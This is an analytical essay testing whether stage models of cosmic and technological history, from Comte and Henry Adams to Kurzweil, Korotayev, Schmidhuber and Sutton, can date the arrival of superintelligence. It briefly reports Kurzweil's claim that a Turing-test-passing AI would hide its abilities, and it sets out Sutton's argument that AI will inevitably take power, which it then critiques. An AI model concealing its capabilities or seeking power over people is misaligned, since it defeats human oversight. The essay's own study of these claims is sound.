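# Do stage-based models of technological progress support predictions about when superintelligence will arrive?

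## What a stage model claims and what a forecast needs

A stage model describes history as a fixed sequence of kinds of organisation, each built on the one before. One version goes from mathematics to physics, biology, intelligence and then superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who hold such a model sometimes infer from it that superintelligence must come, or that it will come around a certain year. Whether the model supports either forecast depends on what it claims about the sequence, which a list of stages alone doesn't specify.

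The list has no standard author, and its many versions have different stages. The futurist Ray Kurzweil counts six epochs. The physicist Max Tegmark, in Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, counts stages of life and makes AI the third. *Easy Bake Universe* (2025), an essay, has five stages: structure, biology, intelligent biology, synthetic life and "proto-structure", a form of existence that no longer depends on biology. Two older schemes come close to the four-word list. The German naturalist Lorenz Oken began in 1809 with "mathesis", roughly the mathematical foundations of everything, and went on through the heavenly bodies and minerals to living things. Hegel went from logic through nature to mind. Trompf's ISKO encyclopedia entry, *Comte's classification of the sciences*, treats both schemes as ways of classifying knowledge, and neither was a timetable.

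### Three readings of one list

Suppose the list gives the order in which kinds of thing appeared in the universe. Most of it is then uncontroversial, since matter came before life and life before minds, but the place of mathematics is disputed. Platonists about mathematics hold that numbers and sets are abstract, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* defines as having no place in space or time and causing nothing. On that view mathematics never began. Intuitionists, according to PhilPapers' *Philosophy of mathematics*, take mathematics to deal with mental constructions, which would move it from the front of the list to somewhere after minds. A defender can reply that mathematics comes first because physical laws presuppose mathematical structure, but that is logical priority, which has no date or duration. As a chronology, the list has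 three entries (matter, life and minds) with two gaps between them.

The same words can instead describe the order in which the sciences matured. *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte* presents roughly this idea, which the French philosopher worked out in lectures from the 1820s onward. Comte held that every branch of knowledge passes through three conditions. People first explain events by supernatural agents, then by abstract forces, and finally stop looking for ultimate causes and look for laws, meaning constant relations of succession and resemblance. He called this last condition "positive". In his account, a science reaches it earlier the more general, simple and independent of other subjects its subject is. Astronomy therefore came first, then physics, chemistry and physiology, with the study of society still to come. He placed mathematics before them all, as their basis. Comte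 noted that six sciences can be arranged in 720 ways, and he thought only one of those orders was right.

Comte's hierarchy supports the modern list less than their resemblance suggests. It ends in sociology and has no separate place for intelligence, and Comte dismissed the psychology of his day because he thought a mind cannot observe its own workings while it performs them. He also thought the positive state was final, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to add a later stage. He expected new knowledge to keep arriving, but he thought the character of knowledge would never change again. He conceded that the order was loose in practice, since a full account of astronomy needs optics, a branch of physics, and all the sciences had grown side by side since the earliest times. According to ISKO's entry, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer went further and denied that any linear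 arrangement of the sciences had a basis in nature or history.

Third, the list could describe the order in which AI masters fields, with mathematics before physics, physics before biology, and general intelligence last. AI results in each field can confirm or refute this order. Comte's reason for his own order would need further argument to apply to AI. He thought general and simple phenomena were easier for people to study, but a machine's progress may depend on how easily a computer can check an answer, or on how much data exists.

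Evidence for one of these readings is not evidence for another. The date of the oldest fossils has no bearing on whether astronomy matured before chemistry, and the history of chemistry does not settle whether biology will be harder for AI than physics. An argument that switches between readings can therefore look better supported than it is.

### From an order to a date

Proponents of a stage model may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the last: that the stages came in the order the model gives, that the order has a direction, that the next stage is inevitable, and that it will come by a certain date.

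The claim that the stages occurred in a particular order is about the past, so historians and scientists can check it. It often comes with a second claim, that each stage depended on the one before. Krohn (2025), in *The Six Epochs of Intelligence Evolution*, explains that each of Kurzweil's epochs builds on the information processing of the previous epoch and could not have happened without it. But showing that a stage needed its predecessor does not show that the predecessor was bound to produce it. Life needs chemistry, yet the Moon has had chemistry for over four billion years without producing life. Even if every stage so far was necessary for the next, there may never be another.

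A proponent who claims that the process has a direction must explain what drives it. Kurzweil offers a mechanism in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*: evolution creates a capability and uses it to create the next, as it used DNA to record its experiments. Here the cause comes before the effect. Other accounts rely on teleology, explaining a process by the end it is supposedly heading toward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists objections to such explanations that the biologist Ernst Mayr identified, including that they posit a special life-force and that they require a future outcome to cause a present event. *Easy Bake Universe* comes close to this kind of explanation when it describes humanity as the material that lets the system reach its next stage. A model with a direction need not be teleological, but its proponent must supply a mechanism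 that doesn't depend on the outcome it leads to. A direction also doesn't supply a date, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton's ages of the universe include none.

Saying that the next stage is inevitable is a much stronger claim than saying that progress has a direction. Anyone who makes it has to rule out everything that could stop the process, such as its fuel running out, the species carrying it dying, or people deciding to halt it. Comte was confident that the revolution in science was "destined to go on to its completion", but he was much less precise about when. He found it hard to date even the part that had already happened, and settled on "about two centuries ago", the time of Bacon, Descartes and Galileo. He said only that the completion was near.

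A date is a stage model's boldest claim only if it is derived from the sequence of stages. Many forecasters estimate the probability of superintelligence by a given year without believing in stages, and their forecasts don't depend on a cosmic direction or an inevitable outcome. A good dated forecast therefore supports a stage model only if knowing the stages made the forecast better.

### What a dated forecast needs

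Turning a stage model into a forecast requires a definition of the next stage, a way to estimate when it will arrive, and an outcome that would show the forecast was wrong.

The definition matters because the popular word "singularity" covers several claims. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that careful accounts combine three separable ideas: an acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for instance, accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. A forecast that "the singularity" will arrive in 2045 could therefore be right about one of these and wrong about another.

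Superintelligence is a better target, though people set different thresholds for it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are each superhuman at one thing. The report uses "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

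To make this concrete, Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The comparison fixes the technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider but reject a higher bar, at which adding a large group of humans to the system would make virtually no difference to its performance.

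This definition is usable, but it is not yet a test. Nobody can assemble the experts and take away everything invented since 2010, and the report describes measuring general intelligence beyond the human level with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem. A forecaster would have to add a substitute test, such as a list of tasks with a named judge. The forecast also depends on which of the report's two definitions the forecaster uses, because a system that matched human experts in every area without surpassing them would fall between the two, and years could pass between meeting one and meeting the other.

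A forecast also needs a clock, a rule that turns past dates into a future one. The sequence of stages alone provides a very poor one. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, life on Earth about 4 billion and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years, so the two gaps are about 9.8 billion and 4 billion years. If the next gap shrinks in the same proportion, superintelligence is about 1.6 billion years away. Predicting a date in this century requires either many more milestones (dated events chosen to mark the start of a stage or a major change within one) or a measured quantity such as population, economic output or computing power.

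Finally, a forecast must be falsifiable. "Superintelligence by the end of 2045" will be wrong if no system has met the bar by then, but a defender of "superintelligence is the next stage" can always say that the stage has not arrived yet. Probabilistic forecasts are a little harder to test, because one miss does not refute a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance. The usual remedy is to score many forecasts together, which is impossible for a stage model with only one future event. It is therefore even more important that the model's proponents say beforehand what they would take as evidence against it.

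### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Most proposed clocks are curves fitted to past data, and the choice of curve largely decides whether a date comes out.

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time and is finite at every date, however large it becomes. If it starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 32 after fifty years and 1,024 after a hundred.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that a fitted formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity date. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population that grows at 2 per cent a year and so takes 34.65 years to double. If the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, the next doubling takes 17.3 years, the one after that 8.7, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into twice the first interval, so the singularity date is 69.3 years after the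 start.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out nearly exponential, passes a midpoint and levels off. If the first example, with its ten-year doublings, has a ceiling of 1,000, the quantity after fifty years is 31, close to the exponential's 32. After a hundred years it is 506, and after a hundred and fifty it is 970 and has almost stopped growing.

| Year | Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Hyperbolic, singularity date in year 69.3 | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 |
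|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 32 | 3.6 | 31 |
| 69 | 119 | 231 | 107 |
| 100 | 1,024 | none | 506 |
| 150 | 32,768 | none | 970 |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in general terms why only the hyperbola has a singularity date. Let A be the quantity and f(A) the speed at which it grows. A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting value A₀ to infinity gives the time A takes to become infinite. If the speed is kA, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long, so the infinitely many doublings needed take for ever. If the speed is kA², growth is hyperbolic and the total time is finite, at 1/(kA₀). For the logistic curve, the speed is kA(1 − A/K), which falls to zero as A nears the ceiling K, so A never gets past K.

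Accelerating progress does not by itself imply a singularity date. If successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the doubling times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no date at which a singularity occurs. Ord shows that a family of equations behaves in roughly this way, growing faster than any exponential but remaining finite at every date. He adds that self-feeding growth can reach a singularity only if the time needed to complete one feedback loop also approaches zero, a physical condition that modellers tend to leave out.

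Past data may not reveal which case applies. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, a paper about runaway prices, points out that in any process that moves in discrete steps, the doubling time cannot shrink below one step. The curve then turns into an exponential of an exponential, which never reaches infinity but is practically indistinguishable from a curve that does until about one step before the supposed date. For world population, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) puts the limit at a human lifespan. In its formula, the growth time (the reciprocal of the growth rate) was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago, so by now it would have fallen below a human lifespan.

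Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to flatten such a curve into an S-shape well before the singularity. The formula must therefore stop being true by the singularity date at the latest.

The hyperbola still tempts forecasters because its date barely depends on how capable a superintelligence has to be. In the example, it passes 1,000 shortly before year 69.3 and a million less than a month later. The exponential passes 1,000 around year 100 and a million around year 199, so the choice of definition moves its date by about a century. But the definition matters so little for the hyperbola because the curve rises so steeply just before the singularity date, and the people who use it expect it to fail there.

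## The view that the stages speed up and so give a date

If each stage is shorter than the one before by a fixed rule, the remaining stages may fit into a span that we can calculate, which gives a date. People have made such calculations for more than a century. The strongest recent ones use long lists of milestones, and two lists by scholars who did not know of each other's work give almost the same year.

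### Adams's square roots

The American historian Henry Adams, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), took his idea of a stage from physical chemistry, in which ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He treated a phase of history as a period in which human thought kept one direction. The phase ended when thought had gathered enough speed and volume to change direction sharply, as heated water turns to steam. He discarded Comte's divisions as unessential and started from the one change he believed nobody disputed, the break between 1500 and 1700 that separates Augustine from Francis Bacon. He dated the new Mechanical Phase from 1600.

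To find a rate, he estimated that society had a thousand times more power in 1900 than in 1800, whether measured in horsepower, heat or voltage, which is ten doublings in a century. He compared this with a comet falling towards the sun, but even the comet of 1843, which rounded the sun at about 350 miles a second, gained speed too slowly to match. So he borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity, by which the average motion of each phase is the square of the average motion in the phase before. If the Religious Phase has a value of 36, the Mechanical Phase has 1,296 and the next phase about 1.7 million.

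Adams applied the rule to time, so each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The Mechanical Phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Religious Phase must have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. Adams could check this figure only loosely, against his claim that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years since human thought began. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which he gave as about 17.5, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase would follow for √17.5 years, or about four, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams also considered the possibility that the Mechanical Phase would last another hundred years. The later phases would then last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, and the series would end in about 2025.

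Adams thought the end might be a long stationary period, such as John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or human control of nature's forces on a cosmic scale. He was not forecasting a machine. It is unclear how seriously he meant any of this. *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (Burich, 1987) reports that most historians take the physics in a companion work of 1910 as sincere, while a few think Adams was pushing scientific determinism to an absurd extreme. In the 1909 essay, he left it to physicists to try other values if his did not fit the facts.

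Adams's dates depend heavily on when the Mechanical Phase ends. He suggested that a physicist might end it around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, and the series would then have ended in about 1890, before he wrote. Extending the Mechanical Phase by a century lengthens the last phase by only a few months, a difference Adams called "negligible", but it delays the end of that phase by more than a hundred years.

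The rule also has two mathematical faults that better dates would not fix. First, its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3 centuries, and √3 centuries is 173 years, so a historian who counted in centuries would end the Electric Phase in 2073, while one who counted in months would end it in 1905. Second, the phases never shrink to nothing, because repeated square roots of 300 approach 1. After the phases of 17.3 and 4.2 years come phases of 2.0 and 1.4 years, and then an endless run of phases lasting about a year each. The sequence ends in 1921 only because Adams named just two phases after the Mechanical one.

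A rule that divides each interval by a constant to get the next avoids both faults. It gives the same answer in any unit of time, and its infinitely many intervals add up to a finite time. All the later countdowns use some version of it.

### Kurzweil's epochs and the countdown chart

Adams borrowed his rule from physics by analogy, while Kurzweil offers a cause for the acceleration and far more data. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he treats history as the evolution of patterns of information and divides it into stages by where that information is held.

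| Epoch | Where the information is | What develops next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Technology that masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Biology's methods inside the technology | Intelligence that spreads beyond Earth |
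| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

Each epoch's way of handling information brings about the next epoch. DNA guided the evolution of animals with brains. Humans, whose brains could model the world and plan changes to it, used their opposable thumbs to make tools. Some of those tools can now store and evaluate information.

Kurzweil argues that progress accelerates because each new medium changes faster than the last. The most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while the capacity of computers was doubling about every year when he wrote. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in improving it, which speeds progress further. Computing, for example, grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s into an industry with revenue of over a trillion dollars. Kurzweil calls this tendency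 the law of accelerating returns and regards technological evolution as a continuation of biological evolution.

He also answers the objection that progress must level off once it becomes too fast for people to follow. He argues that machines will be doing the work by then. A thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, would fit a thousand years of research into one calendar year. This is a good reason to think that progress could continue after such machines exist, but it doesn't help date their arrival, because it assumes the arrival that the countdown is supposed to predict.

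Kurzweil estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts", changes in fundamental technical approach, doubles every decade. By his reckoning, progress over the whole twentieth century amounted to only about twenty years' worth at the pace of 2000. Progress over the twenty-first would amount to about 20,000 years' worth, a thousand times as much, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. But no year stands out in exponential growth. In 2045 the pace would be about 23 times that of 2000, and in 2055 about 45 times.

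His chart "Countdown to Singularity" seems to do better. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, both on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall roughly on a straight line from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

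Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he had picked events to fit the trend. He plotted fifteen lists of key events together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the same trend appeared with more scatter. He then added a version by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped similar events from such lists into 28 "canonical milestones".

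### A hyperbola through two lists

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a formula to Modis's milestones, which Kurzweil had not done with his own chart. He used Modis's milestones because Modis had published their dates. Korotayev works in "big history", which treats cosmic, biological and human history as one subject. Like Kurzweil, he left out the Big Bang and started with the Milky Way, which leaves 27 milestones.

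His first step was to turn times into rates, as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done in 2003. One year divided by the time to the next milestone gives a number of milestones per year. Modis places the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 100 years before, so the gap is 125 years and the rate in 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 a year. Korotayev then searched for the singularity date at which a simple curve passed closest to all the points. The best fit was

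y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. For 1775 this gives 0.0081, almost exactly the observed rate. The fit has an R² of 0.999, which means that the curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the data.

In the formula, the rate of milestones is inversely proportional to the time left before 2029. Two billion years ago there was about one milestone per billion years. In AD 29 there was about one per thousand years, and in 1829 about one per century. Each milestone therefore comes roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029. The table compares some of the gaps on Modis's list with those the formula gives.

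| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next milestone on the list | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.95 billion |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 209 million |
| First flowering plants | 139 million | 84 million | 68 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
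| Democracy and city states | 2,437 | 997 | 1,201 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

This is a remarkable match for so simple a formula, although the R² exaggerates it. The gaps on the list range from six billion years to 45 years, and an error of 50 per cent barely lowers the R² over so wide a range. The gap after the first stone tools, for example, is 54 per cent longer than the formula gives. Errors of that size matter more for a forecast. Modis's last milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, is dated 1995. The formula puts the next ones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027, but a similar error in the first of these gaps would move the first date from 2012 to 2020.

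Billions of years of data also do little to pin down the singularity date. Moving the date from 2029 to 2129 would lengthen the formula's gap after the first stone tools by 49 years in a million. The early milestones support the shape of the curve, but the date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, those since about the Renaissance.

The best evidence that the pattern is real comes from Panov's separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", which starts with the origin of life. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources and Panov in Moscow largely from works by Russian scientists, and they had no source in common. Their lists differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, and few correspond. Yet when Korotayev fitted the same kind of curve to Panov's list, he got a singularity date of 2027, with an R² of 0.9991. Neither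 Modis nor Panov had tried this formula on his own list. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both men's milestones and still has many complaints about their selection and dating, but the agreement between the two fits persuaded him to take them seriously.

The agreement rules out one person's taste as the source of the curve, but both compilers could have shared a bias, such as recency bias, the tendency to list more events as important the closer they are to the present. The two-year difference between the dates also makes them look more precise than they are. Panov had used another method on his own list, treating the gaps between milestones as a series in which each is shorter than the last by a factor of 2.67, and had found a singularity date of 2004. The same milestones give dates 23 years apart, depending on how the analyst extends them.

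Korotayev notes that world population growth also points to a similar date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population figures from AD 1 to 1958 and found a singularity in November 2026. This suggests a cause for the acceleration in human history. More people means more inventors, who bring the next breakthrough sooner, and the breakthrough lets the population grow further. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew between successive revolutions by about the same factor as the gaps between them shrank, between 2.5 and 2.8. Researchers can therefore measure this mechanism, but only for the human part of the curve. Korotayev warns against reading much into how closely the dates agree, and he thinks change begins to slow around then.

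### Exponential or hyperbolic

Kurzweil repeatedly calls the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev shows that it is hyperbolic, at least on Modis's list. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for the rate and an ordinary scale for time, exponential growth makes a straight line, but the milestones curve sharply upwards. Korotayev finds the mistake surprising because, a few pages after the countdown chart, Kurzweil explains what a mathematical singularity is and draws a curve of the same shape.

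Measured in years, the growth is hyperbolic because the milestones come faster and faster. In Korotayev's formula, doubling the rate quadruples the speed at which it rises, as in any hyperbolic growth. It is easy to mistake this for exponential growth, because the gap between milestones shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one to the next, which is an exponential decline when counted in milestones.

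The hyperbola and the ten-year doubling give very different histories. On the hyperbola, the rate doubles whenever the time left before 2029 halves. That took a hundred years from 1829 and takes fourteen and a half from 2000, so Kurzweil's figure of a decade matches the hyperbola only around 2009. Between 1800 and 2000, the rate rises about eightfold on the hyperbola, whereas doubling every decade would have raised it a millionfold. *The Six Epochs* describes the ten-year doubling as the pace "right now", which allows for slower doubling in the past. But if the doubling time keeps shrinking, the growth is faster than exponential. Kurzweil sometimes speaks of "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but that has no singularity date either.

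Kurzweil also rejects the date his chart would supply. He writes that growth rates will remain finite and will look vertical only to people with unenhanced intelligence. The chart's hyperbola would reach its singularity in 2029, but Kurzweil puts the Singularity, as he uses the word, at 2045.

### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gets a date by simple addition. He starts with the history of computing. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623, and about two centuries later Charles Babbage conceived of a program-controlled computer. About a century later, between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing laid the foundations of computer science and Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled machines. Half a century later, in 1990, Tim Berners-Lee created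 the World Wide Web.

If the intervals keep halving, the next radical change comes 25 years after the Web, in 2015, and the one after that 12.5 years later. The remaining intervals (25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on) add up to 50 years, so the series converges in 2040. Schmidhuber allows a range from 2030 to 2040. He notes that single machines should by then approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined, if computers keep getting about a thousand times faster each decade.

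He finds the same pattern in human history as a whole. He counts back from 2040 in powers of two, using lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans begin to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, or about 41,000 years. The invention of the bow and arrow comes at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128, writing at 64, and Greek democracy and science at 32. Printing in China comes at 16, the Mongol Empire and the Renaissance at 8, the first steam engines of the Industrial Revolution at 4, and combustion engines and cheap electricity at 2. The first commercial computers and spacecraft come at one lifetime, and the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime.

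The halving rule avoids the faults of Adams's square roots, and its factor of two is close to the one on Modis's list. Panov's larger factor need not count against it, because dividing the same history into fewer stages gives a larger factor without necessarily changing the date. But this second series is weaker evidence than Korotayev's fits, because Schmidhuber chose the end date first and then looked for events within about 10 per cent of each mark, which allows some 4,000 years on either side of the first. Several marks also match more than one event. The one at eight lifetimes covers Chinese and European voyages of exploration, guns, Western printing and the Reformation, as well as the empire and the Renaissance. With that much freedom, an end date some years earlier or later would probably have worked about as well. Schmidhuber himself suspects that the pattern may come from the way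 people remember the past.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil reached his two famous dates by a different route, which starts from the price of computing.

Kurzweil's forecast for a computer that passes the Turing test is 2029. A machine passes if judges who question it and some people by text cannot tell which is which. In *The Six Epochs* he expected supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, personal computers with the same power by about 2020, and the software by the mid-2020s. Combining these estimates gave a date at the end of the 2020s. In remarks that the LifeArchitect website reproduces on its page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls using the price data in 1999 to predict human-level computers by 2029.

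This forecast extends a measured trend for hardware but relies on brain research for software. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the book's argument. Kurzweil reasoned that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, databases of scans were growing as fast, and working models followed closely behind the data, so researchers would understand the brain well enough in time. AI Impacts objects that he never compares this progress with hardware progress or measures it in years, so nobody can tell whether the software would be ready by the forecast date.

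For 2045, AI Impacts sets out a longer calculation, which goes as follows:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
3. The world will by then spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, which is a billion purchases of a thousand dollars each. A year's new machines will therefore supply at least 10²⁶ computations per second, as much as all human brains.
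4. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. At the same spending, each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil judged that the change would be profound enough in the mid-2040s but not in the early 2030s. He gives the same criterion in answers to readers' questions, where he says he chose 2045 because the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

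Kurzweil's date depends on his choice of the billionfold level, but he gives no reason for choosing a billion rather than a thousand or a million, each of which would give a different date on an exponential curve. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough, and suggests that the billionfold level makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened.

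The calculation also requires very fast growth. A billionfold gain is about thirty doublings, or one about every five months between the early 2030s and 2045. In 2005 Kurzweil reported a doubling about every year and expected the pace to increase. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. He also calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is roughly the same pace. Thirty doublings at that pace take forty years, so if the early 2030s remained the starting point and spending stayed the same, the billionfold level would arrive in the early 2070s.

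Neither calculation uses the epochs. They do, however, give a reason to expect the price trend to outlast any one kind of hardware. If each technology helps to build its successor, prices could keep falling after transistors reach their physical limits. Kurzweil notes that the trend predates the transistor and traces it back to electromechanical devices of the 1880s. The stage model therefore helps support the claim that the trend will continue, but the predicted year comes from the price data.

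The 2024 book shows even more clearly that the Fifth Epoch's date comes from the AI forecast. Kurzweil keeps both dates and calls the computing power that a constant dollar buys "the most important trend powering our technological civilization". He writes that humanity is still in the Fourth Epoch and that passing the Turing test, which he anticipates for 2029, will bring it to the Fifth.

Kurzweil has kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity, but he has somewhat changed what he means by it. In 2005, he meant the year in which the machine intelligence created would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. In his 2024 book, he means that people will have joined their brains to computers and extended their minds "many millions-fold". Neither is a forecast of when superintelligence will first exist. Kurzweil expects that a system able to pass the Turing test will already be so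 much better than the best humans in most fields that it will have to hide its abilities to pass. The book's cover copy puts superintelligent AI in the 2030s. On his own account, then, superintelligence comes some years before the Singularity, so it is a mistake for forecasters to quote 2045 as his date for superintelligence.

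## The view that the sequence gives a direction but no date

Kurzweil's dates come from the price of computing, so someone could drop them and keep the stages. Several thinkers hold roughly this position. They regard machine intelligence as the next step in a process much older than humanity, but they don't use the process to predict a year. The claims they can make about superintelligence depend on what they think drives the process.

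### An age of design

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training machines by trial, error and reward), has the shortest list. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, he counts four great stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and people are now giving rise to designed beings.

Sutton explains the latest change as a move from replication to design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, and parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand how their product works, so they can change it in ways and at speeds that reproduction doesn't allow. Eventually AIs may design other AIs without any replication.

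This distinction fits buildings better than it fits today's AI. Patel objects that people don't fully understand the systems they are creating, and Sutton's method would leave much of that problem unsolved. His *Creating Human-level AI*, an older set of slides, recommends that researchers design only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to computation and data. People who built a mind this way might know little more about how it works than parents know about how their child's mind works.

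The slides also include a dated list of milestones. The Earth formed 4.5 billion years ago and life began 3.7 billion. Language is 100,000 years old, writing 5,000, the Industrial Revolution 200 and the computer 70. Sutton put a question mark beside artificial intelligence and superintelligence, followed by an ellipsis for whatever comes after them. He could have fitted a curve to the dates and used it to predict a year, since the gaps shrink much as they do on Modis's list.

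Tegmark's three stages of life, described in a book excerpt in Scientific American, also differ in what life can design. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, evolves both its hardware (its body) and its software (its knowledge and the rules it acts on). Life 2.0, such as a human, evolves its hardware but designs much of its software by learning. Life 3.0 will design both. The boundaries are fuzzy, and Tegmark would allow mice to count as 1.1 and people with artificial knees as 2.1.

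The mechanism behind Tegmark's stages is the advantage of adapting quickly. Bacteria may need many generations to evolve resistance to a drug, whereas a girl who learns she has a peanut allergy changes her diet at once. His timing comes from outside the stages, from his report that many researchers think Life 3.0 may arrive during the coming century.

Neither scheme has much to do with superintelligence. Sutton's age of design begins when designed things, including buildings, become the most prominent. A machine of modest ability would qualify as Tegmark's Life 3.0 if it could redesign and copy itself. Tegmark defines life as something that can retain its complexity and replicate, so a superintelligence that could not replicate would not be alive.

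Both men sometimes write as if the universe had a purpose. Tegmark says that Life 3.0 could enable the universe "to finally fulfill its potential and wake up fully". The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* (2026) says that people can view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and should then embrace it with courage and pride. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, criticises a similar idea in Kurzweil and the scientist James Lovelock, that humanity fulfils a cosmic destiny by inventing AI. But Sutton uses the cosmic story mainly to recommend an attitude towards AI, and he argues from different premises that machines will take over.

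### The argument from incentives

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument for what he calls succession:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

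He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable. He never mentions earlier stages of the universe in his argument, so it would be just as strong if there had been none.

Much of the argument's force comes from present incentives. According to the Sutton slides, strong economic incentives push towards human-level and superhuman AI, and there is "too much value, too many independent actors" for a ban to hold, so nobody can arrange for research to stop, at human level or before it. The claim that researchers will understand intelligence rests instead on the premises that people are biological machines and that science can eventually reverse-engineer a machine. Sutton thinks improvements must then be possible, because designers have materials that evolution lacked and can escape local optima, which are designs that no small change improves and in which natural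 selection gets stuck. The claim about power does generalise from the past, but from the history of animals and societies rather than of stars.

Patel accepts all four steps, but two of them are open to doubt. First, people can agree to stop one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Countries with very different governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although substitutes made that agreement much cheaper than a halt to AI would be. Second, greater intelligence brings power only to something that can act on it and wants to. The most intelligent people generally do not run their countries. A large enough gap in ability might still bring power, as it did for people over chimpanzees, but then the conclusion depends on the size of the gap.

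The word "inevitable" also overstates what Sutton has argued. In the slides, he says that even if AI is possible, it is not inevitable, because humanity might destroy itself first. He put the chance that AI will happen at "very probably, say 90%". The incentives support this claim better than they support inevitability, because they would disappear if humanity did.

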